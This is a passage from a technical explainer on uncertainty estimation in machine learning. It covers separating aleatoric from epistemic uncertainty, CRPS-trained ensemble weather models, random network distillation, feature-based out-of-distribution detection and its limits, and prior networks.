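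To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Depeweg and colleagues draw one setting of the weights and hold it fixed, so any remaining variation in the outcome must come from z and ε. They measure this variation for many settings and take the average as the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic uncertainty is the total uncertainty minus this average.

The method has an entropy version and a variance version. Both use the formulas for ensembles, with a weight setting in place of each ensemble member. This network does not output the variance or the entropy, so both must be estimated from simulated outcomes. For the entropy, Depeweg and colleagues drew 500 weight settings and 500 values of z, and used the distances between neighbouring outcomes to estimate it. They note that entropy is difficult to estimate when a prediction consists of many numbers.

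The two versions can give different results. Suppose half of the plausible weight settings predict +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the other half predict a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. All settings have the same mean, so the variance version gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The entropy version gives almost 1 bit if ε is small, because a single observed outcome would nearly always show which half is right.

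Neither version separates noise from a stochastic target. If a faulty gauge sometimes jumped by a fixed amount, z would represent the jumps just as it represents real variation in the load.

### Testing the split on toy problems

Depeweg and colleagues tried the method on three problems. In the first, the label was 7 sin x plus bell-curve noise whose size varied with x. The 750 training points clustered around −4, 0 and 4. The epistemic estimate was correctly high in the gaps between the clusters, but the total uncertainty did not show where new data would help.

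In the second problem, each label was either 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The network learned both branches. Its aleatoric estimate was lowest near the point where the curves cross, and its epistemic estimate rose at larger x, where there were fewer training points.

The third problem was wet chicken, with 7,500 random moves as training data. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner next to the waterfall, although a different corner had the least data. The waterfall makes the motion harder to learn, so the network needs more data there. Counting the data near each position would not have identified this corner as the most uncertain.

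They then let the network choose its own training data. In each of 150 rounds, it picked 5 of 50 random candidates, received their labels and trained again from scratch. One version picked the candidates with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and another picked those with the highest total uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for fitting curves, also picked by total uncertainty but could only represent bell-curve noise. The table gives the log-likelihood of the test data, averaged over five repetitions, where higher is better.

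| Problem | Network, by epistemic | Network, by total | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies with x | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
| Two branches | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

The split helped in the first and third problems. It made little difference in the second, where total and epistemic uncertainty rise in the same places.

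The network approximates the exact Bayesian calculation, and the approximation has an adjustable setting. At the setting used above, the split resembled that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the reference. As Depeweg and colleagues moved the setting towards variational Bayes, a widely used approximation, z accounted for more and more of the variation until the epistemic part vanished. The model and the data stayed the same, so the choice of approximation alone can decide how much uncertainty counts as epistemic.

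### Weighing the two risks in a control policy

Depeweg and colleagues, some of whom worked at Siemens, wanted to use the split to control machines. They assume that an engineer has a log of a machine's past states and actions but can't experiment further. The engineer first trains the latent-variable network on the log, so that it predicts the next state from the current state and action. A second network, the policy, then learns to choose actions by controlling this simulated machine. Training adjusts the policy to minimize

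expected total cost + the sum over all time steps of √(β² × epistemic variance + γ² × aleatoric variance)

Both variances refer to the cost at that time step. The engineer chooses β and γ, which set how strongly to avoid model error and randomness. If they are equal, the formula penalizes the ordinary standard deviation of the cost, as earlier methods did.

To estimate the variances, the software draws 50 weight settings and simulates 25 runs with each. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the 50 average costs, and the aleatoric estimate is the average variance of the cost within each group of 25 runs. The separation is slightly imperfect because an average over 25 random runs is itself random, so a twenty-fifth of the aleatoric variance ends up in the epistemic estimate.

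Suppose the crusher has two possible policies. Policy A stays at speeds that the records cover but accepts lumpy rock. Policy B runs smoothly at a speed with few records.

| Per time step | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 9 |
| Epistemic variance | 1 | 9 |
| Aleatoric variance | 9 | 1 |
| Penalized cost, β = γ = 1 | 13.2 | 12.2 |
| Penalized cost, β = 1, γ = 0 | 11 | 12 |
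| Penalized cost, β = 0, γ = 1 | 13 | 10 |

Both policies have a total variance of 10, so a penalty on the total leads to choosing B, which has the lower cost. Only the penalty on epistemic variance alone leads to choosing A.

The epistemic term is meant to reduce model error, the squared difference between the expected cost on the real machine and in the simulation. Nobody can compute it in advance, but if the real machine behaves like a random draw from the plausible weight settings, its expected value equals the epistemic variance. If the model is misspecified, the real machine doesn't behave like any of these settings, and the error can be much larger than this variance.

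Depeweg and colleagues tested the criterion on two simulators. The first, the industrial benchmark, imitates properties of industrial systems. Its log contained 30,000 transitions, produced by a policy that tried to keep two of the three controls between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a risk penalty, the new policy had high costs. In one example, the actual costs diverged from the predicted ones after about 20 of the 100 steps.

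With β = 4 and γ = 0, predicted and actual costs were similar, and the actual cost was lower than without a penalty. With β = 0 and γ = 4, the costs varied less between runs, but the model error was slightly larger. Higher values of β reduced the model error but raised the average cost, presumably because the policy avoided untested settings even where they were better. Policies with γ = 0 gave the best compromise between cost and model error. Replacing these penalties with one on the distance to the nearest training record gave a worse compromise.

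On the second simulator, a wind turbine with a log of about 5,000 transitions, a strong penalty on randomness (γ = 7.5) gave the best compromise. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence affects the turbine's average cost most strongly in the noisy regions. The right weights therefore depend on the machine. The researchers could find these weights by running many policies on the simulators, but someone with a real turbine would have to choose them before knowing how the policies perform.

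### Training on the continuous ranked probability score

Recent weather models also use random inputs. A weather model describes the atmosphere by values at grid points, often about 25 kilometres apart, and processes too small for the grid can affect the weather days later. These processes are unrecorded, like the hardness of the rock, so the outcome is random for anyone who has only the recorded inputs.

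Networks trained on squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm may pass north or south of a city, the network forecasts a weaker storm in both places. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that ensembles of such networks tend to have too little spread, much as the ensembles trained on squared error did for noisy amplitudes.

The newer models don't infer which random numbers belong to which record. Training draws a few sets of random numbers, runs the network once with each, and scores this small sample of forecasts against the actual weather. The score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

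CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(u) − 1[u ≥ y])² du

Here F(u) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most u. The second term is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome y. The score is therefore the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative curve and this step, summed over all values. It also equals

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

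The CRPS is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. When the outcome is +1 or −1, a forecast of 0 always scores 1. The bell curve with variance 1 scores 0.60, and a forecast that gives +1 and −1 equal chances scores 0.50.

A sample of N forecasts needs a correction. Averaging the distance |X − X′| over all N² pairs includes each forecast's distance from itself, which is zero, so it understates the spread. The "fair" CRPS divides the sum by N(N − 1) instead. For two forecasts, it is

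½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The fair version also has a flaw. If the outcome and the first of two forecasts are both 10, the fair score is zero whether the second forecast is 11 or 50. Lang and colleagues therefore use an "almost fair" CRPS, which combines 95 per cent of the fair score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one. With a second forecast of 50, this score is 0.5 instead of zero.

A network can score well on its training data without spreading its predictions more widely where there is no data. Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, tested networks that take random inputs and are trained to minimize a generalization of the CRPS. The networks captured aleatoric uncertainty well but missed epistemic uncertainty, which suggests that a weather model needs a separate way to represent epistemic uncertainty.

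### Four networks at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks (FGN) distinguish epistemic uncertainty from the weather's randomness. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four networks separately and treated their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Each network has about 180 million parameters and receives 32 random numbers, which represent the weather's randomness. These numbers change how the network rescales its internal values, so each draw in effect produces a slightly different network.

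Each forecast covers 15 days in six-hour steps. Every step uses the previous two states as input and draws new random numbers, but the same network computes the whole forecast. Each of the four networks produces 14 forecasts, which together form an ensemble of 56 members.

The loss scores every location separately, so independent models for each location could score well and still combine into an unrealistic weather map. But FGN uses the same 32 numbers for the whole globe to generate 87 million output values. Alet and colleagues suspect that, under this constraint, the easiest way to score well everywhere is to learn how the weather in different places is connected.

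They compared FGN with GenCast, DeepMind's previous system, on the weather of 2023. GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast over many passes, whereas FGN needs one pass per step and is eight times faster. FGN's CRPS was better for 99.9 per cent of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time, by 6.5 per cent on average. For averages over larger areas, which depend on how the weather in different places is related, the improvement was 8.7 per cent.

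FGN predicted the positions of tropical cyclones three to five and a half days ahead about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time. Some of this advantage came from FGN's shorter time steps, which make storms easier to track, but a version of FGN with GenCast's 12-hour steps was still more accurate than GenCast at lead times of two days or more.

Forecasters check an ensemble's spread by dividing its standard deviation by the typical error of its average. The ratio should be close to 1, and lower values mean overconfidence. FGN's ratio was close to 1 at all forecast times, while GenCast's was slightly worse during the first five to seven days.

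These scores measure the combined forecast, so they can't show whether the random numbers and the four networks each represent the right kind of uncertainty. Even a smaller, simpler version of FGN with only one network beat GenCast on almost every measure, so most of FGN's lead may have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. A variance estimated from only four networks is very imprecise. If their predictions follow a bell curve, the estimate's standard error is about 80 per cent of the true variance.

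During development, Alet and colleagues also replaced one of the networks because it produced unstable forecasts. This was sensible for a weather service, but the ensemble's disagreement now reflects only the networks they accepted. Google offers FGN forecasts as WeatherNext 2, with 64 members, and now recommends WeatherNext 3 for new projects.

### One network at the European weather centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its own system, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It is the operational form of Lang and colleagues' AIFS-CRPS and produces 51 forecasts at a time, all from one network with 229 million parameters. The network receives random numbers at each of about 40,000 points on its internal grid, rather than 32 numbers for the whole globe.

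Lang and colleagues write that the network learns to represent "model uncertainty" through these random numbers. Meteorologists use this term for everything that makes a forecast model inexact, including processes too small for the grid. Alet and colleagues count those processes as aleatoric. AIFS ENS does not separately represent doubt about which network fits the data. In the ECMWF training course *Uncertainty Quantification*, Clare (2024) listed it as "still unknown" whether random inputs capture all the uncertainty.

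The forecasts are nevertheless good. Lang and colleagues found that, from February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS scored 5 to 20 per cent better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere, but could score worse above about 16 kilometres. In a later comparison over a full year, *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) found improvements of up to 25 per cent, although the physics-based ensemble remained better for wind near the ground. FGN's 6.5 per cent isn't comparable with these figures because it was measured against GenCast, which had already beaten the physics-based ensemble.

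The spread of AIFS ENS was too large for a range of variables, possibly because the system counts the same errors twice. During training, all members start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, and the random inputs have to account for the effects of errors in that estimate. In operation, however, 50 of the members also started from states deliberately altered to represent the same errors. The same double counting can occur with noisy sensors.

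Lang and colleagues acknowledge that training may mix the two sources, and they plan to try training with altered starting states. They think the excess spread more likely comes from the size of the alterations, which ECMWF had chosen for the physics-based ensemble, whose errors are larger. In first tests, changing the size improved the match between spread and error. FGN starts all its members from one unaltered state and has about the right spread, which is consistent with either explanation.

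AIFS also faced a distribution shift in 2026, when ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system that supplies its starting states and so changed their statistical properties. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in near-ground temperature rose by up to 20 per cent when the first version of AIFS received the new states. Training on the CRPS does not teach the network to widen the spread in such a case, because the network learned the effect of its random inputs from the old states.

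ECMWF knew about the upgrade in advance and gave a second version further training on several months of experimental data from the new system. This removed the loss of accuracy, except for a small loss in Arctic temperatures. ECMWF introduced the new AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026, the same day as the upgrade. It also replaced the almost fair CRPS with a loss function that scores the forecasts at several spatial scales.

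## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) scores how unfamiliar an input is without forecasting anything, whereas the weather models had to produce forecasts before anyone could judge their uncertainty. RND uses no labels, so a poor gauge or an erratic load cannot affect the score.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for software that learns to play video games. Such software learns from the points it earns, but in some games random play hardly ever earns any. The method adds a reward for reaching screens that differ from earlier ones.

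### Copying a random network

The method uses two networks. The first, g, has random parameters that never change. Its outputs mean nothing, but they provide a label for every input. The second network, the predictor u, trains on these labels until it copies g on the training inputs. The novelty score of a new input x is the squared gap between the two, summed over all outputs:

score(x) = ‖u(x) − g(x)‖²

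Suppose a quarry has records of its crusher at speeds between 800 and 1,200 revolutions a minute. Up to 1,200, g happens to equal the speed divided by 200, and above that it rises three times as steeply. The predictor learns the straight line from the records and continues it above 1,200, because it has no records from the steeper part.

| Speed | g | Predictor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.01 |
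| 1,600 | 12 | 8 | 16 |

A different g might not bend before 1,600, and the score there would then be close to zero. Engineers therefore give both networks many outputs. Each output of g is a different random function, so at least some are likely to bend.

A predictor that copied g perfectly everywhere would have zero error on every input, and g itself is such a predictor. Burda and colleagues tested whether ordinary training comes close to this, using images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on mixtures of the digit 0 and one other digit, keeping the total number of images the same. Predictors trained on fewer images of the other digit had larger errors on new images of that digit, so they had not learned to copy g everywhere.

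The inputs also need rescaling, because g can't adjust to their range during training as an ordinary network can. If they are badly scaled, g's outputs may hardly vary.

In the difficult game *Montezuma's Revenge*, software rewarded only for novelty consistently found more than half of the rooms. When the game's own points were added to the reward, the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. This is good evidence that the novelty score separates new screens from familiar ones, but mistakes matter less in a game. An unnecessary detour does the player little harm, whereas a confidence indicator has to work the first time an unfamiliar input appears.

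### Why random outcomes don't raise the score

Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error. The table compares a network that forecasts the crusher's load with one that copies g.

| Source of error | Forecasting the load | Copying g |
|---|---|---|
| Too few similar examples | Yes | Yes |
| Stochastic target | Yes | No, g has one answer per input |
| Misspecification | Yes | No, if the predictor can represent g |
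| Learning dynamics | Yes | Yes |

Misspecification here includes missing information, such as an unrecorded type of rock. The predictor has all the information it needs to copy g, because g depends only on the recorded inputs. "Learning dynamics" refers to training that fails to find the best available parameters.

Only the first source is a reason to call an input unfamiliar. If the load has a variance of 4 at an ordinary setting, even the best forecast has an average squared error of 4 there, however many records the quarry has. A novelty score based on forecast errors would always flag this setting. By contrast, g always returns the same value for the same readings, so the predictor's error can shrink towards zero.

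Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. Software rewarded for failing to predict the next image will stay in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next frame. RND removes the randomness from the target but not from the input. Every frame of static is a new input, so the score stays high until the predictor has learned g across all such frames.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out two remaining weaknesses of the RND score: it has no natural unit, and how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the network trains. Two settings with a hundred records each can therefore have different scores. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps RND's basic mechanism but replaces the single random network with a distribution of them. Its experiments suggest that seemingly small choices in the random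 function and the training can substantially affect exploration.

### The equivalence with ensembles

For eight years, RND had little theory behind it. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) then proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that the score measures the same thing as an ensemble's disagreement if the networks are infinitely wide, meaning their hidden layers have infinitely many units.

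The proof makes several further assumptions. The networks are fully connected, and their starting parameters are drawn independently from a normal distribution. They train on a fixed data set, use all the records at every step, and take infinitely small steps until they fit the data exactly. The ensemble members, the predictor and g all have the same design.

In such wide networks, each parameter changes very little during training, so the output is approximately a linear function of the parameters. Correcting the output at a training input X also changes the output at another input x. The size of this change depends on the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, X), which stays fixed during training. The kernel is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at the two inputs.

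The argument is easiest to follow with a single training record, with input X and label y. Let a = Θ(x, X)/Θ(X, X), the share of a correction at X that carries over to x. A network that starts as the function f₀ ends as

f(x) = f₀(x) + a(y − f₀(X))

The starting functions average to zero, so the ensemble's average prediction is ay. Subtracting it gives one member's deviation from the average:

f₀(x) − a f₀(X)

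The label has cancelled out. Now let the predictor start as u₀ and train on the label g(X). It ends as u₀(x) + a(g(X) − u₀(X)). Subtracting g(x) and writing d for the initial gap u₀ − g gives

u(x) − g(x) = d(x) − a d(X)

This is the expression for the ensemble with d in place of f₀. Since u₀ and g are independent and have the same distribution, d has twice the variance of f₀, so the expected squared gap is twice the ensemble's variance. One equation in the paper omits the factor of two, but the proof includes it. With more records, a becomes a row of numbers and the same steps apply.

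If the starting outputs have a variance of 1, their correlation between x and X is 0.9, and a is 0.9, the ensemble's variance at x is 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19. The expected RND score is twice that, 0.38. Both are zero at X itself. Where no correction carries over, the variance is 1 and the expected score is 2.

The proof also covers networks with many outputs. In an infinitely wide network, the outputs are independent even though they share the hidden layers. Half the average squared gap over K outputs then has the same distribution as the variance estimated from K + 1 separate networks. Three outputs give an estimate only as precise as one from DeepMind's four weather networks, but 512 outputs reduce the standard error to 6 per cent of the true variance. Adding outputs takes far less computation than training 513 networks.

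### The Bayesian version

An ordinary ensemble's variance isn't exactly Bayesian, even at infinite width, because one kernel describes how the functions vary before training and another describes how corrections at the training inputs carry over to other inputs. The exact Bayesian calculation uses the same kernel for both.

Zanger and colleagues remove the difference by changing g. The kernel Θ is the sum of a contribution from the last layer, which equals the covariance of the starting outputs, and a contribution from all earlier layers. They construct a random target whose covariance equals the second contribution. The predictor's starting outputs supply the first, so the initial gap has covariance Θ. With one training record, the final gap then has the variance

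Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X)²/Θ(X, X)

which is the exact Bayesian variance for an infinitely wide network. Adding one output's gap to the average prediction gives one sample from the Bayesian predictive distribution.

They tested both results on small networks with two layers, three inputs and ten training points. The difference between the RND errors and the corresponding ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks became wider. This supports the mathematics, but a test with ten training points is weak evidence about practical networks.

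The biggest gap between theory and practice is that finite networks change their internal features during training. An ensemble's members learn features that help predict the labels, but an RND predictor never receives those labels, so its features may develop differently. Zanger and colleagues leave this question open, along with the effect of data that change during training, as in the video games.

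Because the labels cancel, neither of the two equivalent quantities can be used to detect labeling mistakes. Both also depend on the scale of the starting parameters, as Young found for ensembles.

### Orthonormal certificates

In *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018) train a set of functions, which they call certificates, to return zero on all training data. This is an even simpler target than the output of a random network. A nonzero output for a new input is evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

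The certificates take as input the features of an existing network, which are the values in its last layer before the output. If φ(x) is the list of features and the columns of the matrix C are linear certificates, training minimizes

average loss of Cᵀφ(x) against 0 + λ‖CᵀC − I‖

and the novelty score is ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖². The second term pushes the certificates towards length 1 and right angles to each other. Without it, setting C to zero would be a perfect solution and every input would score zero.

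Suppose a network has two features that are always equal in the training data, as in (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The difference between the features, divided by √2 to give the certificate length 1, is zero for every training record. A new input with features (3, 1) scores (2/√2)² = 2. An input with features (10, 10) scores zero, although it lies far outside the training data. Under squared error, linear certificates find the directions in which the training features vary least, and they miss changes along the other directions. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz derive bounds for bell-curve features, and these bounds imply the same thing.

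They tested the method on four collections of small images, each with ten classes. They trained networks on five classes and used the other five as unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that an unfamiliar image scores higher than a familiar one.

| Score | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Clothing | Digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
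| Certificates without the λ term | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of one network | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| RND | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Classifier trained on both groups | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The certificates performed about as well as dropout, which required training the whole network from scratch. Their results were also stable for any λ above 1, which helps when an engineer has no unfamiliar examples to tune the settings with. However, the entropy of a single network's output came surprisingly close, and it did better on house numbers.

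RND did little better than guessing on photographs when it was applied to last-layer features instead of the images. The theory that RND should match an ensemble therefore offers no guarantee for the features of a finite, trained network. The test didn't measure how well RND works on raw inputs.

### Distance in a network's features

A more common approach measures how far the features of a new input lie from those of the training data. For each class, an engineer calculates the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the class is

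(φ(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

and the novelty score is the smallest such distance over all classes. The formula weights each direction by how little the training data vary in it. If two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.01, a deviation of 2 in the first adds 2²/4 = 1 to the score, while a deviation of only 0.5 in the second adds 0.5²/0.01 = 25.

The method fails if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then presented dogs as the unfamiliar class. The task had not required the network to learn what separates cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

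Two well-known methods are designed to prevent such overlaps. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a bell curve to the features of each class and uses the resulting density as the score. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training data. Both constrain the layers so that the distances between features roughly reflect the distances between inputs. This constraint makes it harder for a network to discard differences between inputs, but it doesn't determine which differences matter to the user.

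Features can also be sensitive to some foreign objects and almost insensitive to others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a feature-based density estimate detected ink marks in images with an AUROC of 0.81 when the marks looked similar to the part of the image that mattered for the network's task, but only 0.56 when they looked different. For colour charts, the values were 0.60 and 0.58, so similarity made little difference.

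### Why no score suits every shift

Even if the features contain the relevant change, a detector's score has to increase in the direction of that change. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in familiar data, and with mean 2 and the same variance in unfamiliar data. The best score is the feature itself, with an AUROC of 0.92. If the mean in unfamiliar data were −2 instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.08, much worse than guessing.

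The distance from zero is a sensible compromise, with an AUROC of 0.86 in both cases, but it works less well when there are many features. Adding 99 independent features whose distributions don't change lowers its AUROC to about 0.58, because their random variation hides the shift in the one that did.

Li and colleagues found this effect in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They gave the Mahalanobis method an unfair advantage by using the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can't make this choice in advance.

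Larger networks reduce the problem but haven't removed it. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, to see how much information the features contained for telling them apart. For the largest network they tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, this classifier still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test set. They call this error irreducible, but that applies only to linear classifiers, and a more flexible one might do better.

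Density models of the inputs run into a similar difficulty. They estimate p(x), the density of the familiar data at x, and flag inputs with low values. But whether x is more likely to be unfamiliar depends on the ratio

p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar)

and the density of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, making a density model of ImageNet features steadily cruder improved detection, even though the model fitted the familiar data less well. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also reject low density as a criterion and argue that the ratio is the principled score. Using it requires some assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, and the detector will work well only if that assumption is roughly right.

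### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude from these failures that it is misguided to detect unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Distance methods determine whether an input has unusual features. Methods based on the classifier's output probabilities determine whether those probabilities clearly favor one familiar class. Neither determines whether the input comes from a different distribution.

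The second confusion causes errors in both directions. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure about them even though they are familiar. Uncertainty scores separated unfamiliar images from these photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a classifier can be confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. Li and colleagues tested output-based scores on 14 networks, using thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images.

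They extend the criticism to epistemic uncertainty. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer on fixed features, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training data increased.

This argument is convincing for that model but not for epistemic uncertainty in general. The model's last layer is linear, so enough familiar data can determine all of its parameters. But in Young's two-region example, the epistemic uncertainty about the second region stays the same however much data we collect from the first. We can't tell from the number of familiar records which of the two cases a given network resembles.

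A flawed test can make a working detector look useless. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Balachandran presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal, which seems right. A check of 24 standard pairs of data sets flagged only one, which Balachandran had expected to be hard even without such an error. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a linear classifier that received labels for both groups had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched it. The information needed to separate the groups was present, but the detectors had no way to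 locate it without labels.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) provides more evidence for this explanation. Its benchmark consists of 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that belong to none of the thousand classes. The study tested 21 detectors on each of eight networks, as well as eight models that match images with text. At the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, every one of them accepted at least 51 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. One method compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of other names. When that list included the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the method accepted only 6.0 per cent of the unfamiliar images.

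Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier uses the same kind of knowledge and has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines.

### When an unfamiliar input does no harm

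People who rely on a forecast want to know whether it is wrong, but a network can predict well even on an unfamiliar input. The amplitude networks, for example, still predicted well inside the gap that Bahl and colleagues had cut into their training data. A novelty detector could correctly flag every input in that gap, but running an exact calculation for each one would be wasteful.

Training a network to be unsure about anything unusual can make it worse at its task. Li and colleagues trained one network normally and another with an added penalty for confidence on unfamiliar images. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar object, but its accuracy was more than 10 per cent lower on altered images of familiar objects, which a good network should still recognize.

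*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) therefore includes the prediction in the score. It passes the classifier's predicted label to a diffusion model, a type of network that can generate images, and estimates a likelihood. In a test with trucks as the unfamiliar class, the classifier sometimes confidently assigned a truck to another class, but the likelihood was still much lower than for confident, correct predictions. The idea addresses the right problem, but the evidence from this test is a set of selected examples, and Li and colleagues found that another diffusion model failed badly as a detector.

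The choice between raw inputs and features raises the same issue. Suppose the quarry also records humidity, which has never affected the load. On a day of record humidity, RND on the raw readings would raise an alarm, probably a needless one. The features of the load network may have dropped humidity, in which case a detector that uses them would not raise one. That is an advantage unless very damp rock starts to clog the crusher, because the detector would then miss a change that matters.

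Neither detector can catch a worn bearing, because the wear raises the load while the readings stay familiar. The operator can discover the change only by comparing the forecasts with new load measurements.

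## Prior networks and their three kinds of uncertainty

Unlike random network distillation, whose novelty score is unconnected to the forecast, a prior network gives class probabilities and a measure of unfamiliarity in the same output. Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed it in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* so that a classifier could report three kinds of uncertainty separately. "Data uncertainty" is their term for aleatoric uncertainty, including that from overlapping classes and wrong labels. "Distributional uncertainty" arises when an input is unlike the training data, and "model uncertainty" is doubt about the network's parameters. These categories separate the two epistemic sources, distributional and model uncertainty, which Bayesian methods usually treat as one, but they don't separate noise from a stochastic target.

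### A distribution over probabilities

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability of overload for each input. A prior network outputs a distribution over the values that this probability might have. Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per class. For class probabilities π₁ to π_K and parameters α₁ to α_K, its density is proportional to

π₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × π_K^(α_K − 1)

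The predicted probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all parameters. This sum, called the precision, controls the spread. For two classes, if the predicted probability is p and the precision is S, the variance is p(1 − p)/(S + 1).

| Parameters (overload, no overload) | Predicted chance of overload | Standard deviation of that chance | Average entropy | Mutual information |
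|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 1) | 99% | 1 point | 0.07 bits | 0.006 bits |
| (50, 50) | 50% | 5 points | 0.99 bits | 0.007 bits |
| (1, 1) | 50% | 29 points | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

The parameters (100, 1) describe a confident prediction of overload. With (50, 50), the network is confident that the chance of overload is about even. With (1, 1), every chance from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible, which represents ignorance. An ordinary classifier would output 50 per cent in both of the last two cases, which differ only in how widely the distribution spreads over the possible chances.

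The entropy columns use the formula for ensembles, with draws from the Dirichlet in place of the ensemble's networks. Malinin and Gales give exact expressions for both, so computing them takes only one pass through one network. But the formula doesn't separate the two parts cleanly. For (1, 1), it counts 0.72 of the 1 bit as aleatoric, although the distribution represents complete ignorance.

### Sharp and flat targets

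Multiplying all parameters by the same number leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training scores only those probabilities, so it can't distinguish (50, 50) from (1, 1). Malinin and Gales therefore give the network a target distribution for every training input and minimize

average KL(sharp target ‖ output) on familiar inputs + average KL(flat target ‖ output) on unfamiliar inputs

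where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the crusher, the sharp target could be (100, 1) after an overload and (1, 100) otherwise, and the flat target is (1, 1).

The engineer has to choose the precision of the sharp target. Malinin and Gales set it to 1,000 for images of handwritten digits and 100 for the photographs in CIFAR-10. The engineer also has to supply the unfamiliar inputs. For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated them with a simple statistical model whose variance they had increased. For the photographs, they used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of other objects.

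In theory, a third distribution, over the network's parameters, represents model uncertainty. In practice, prior networks use one setting of the parameters, which is assumed to be good enough, so they estimate only data and distributional uncertainty. Estimating all three would require several prior networks, which would remove their computational advantage.

### The original detection scores

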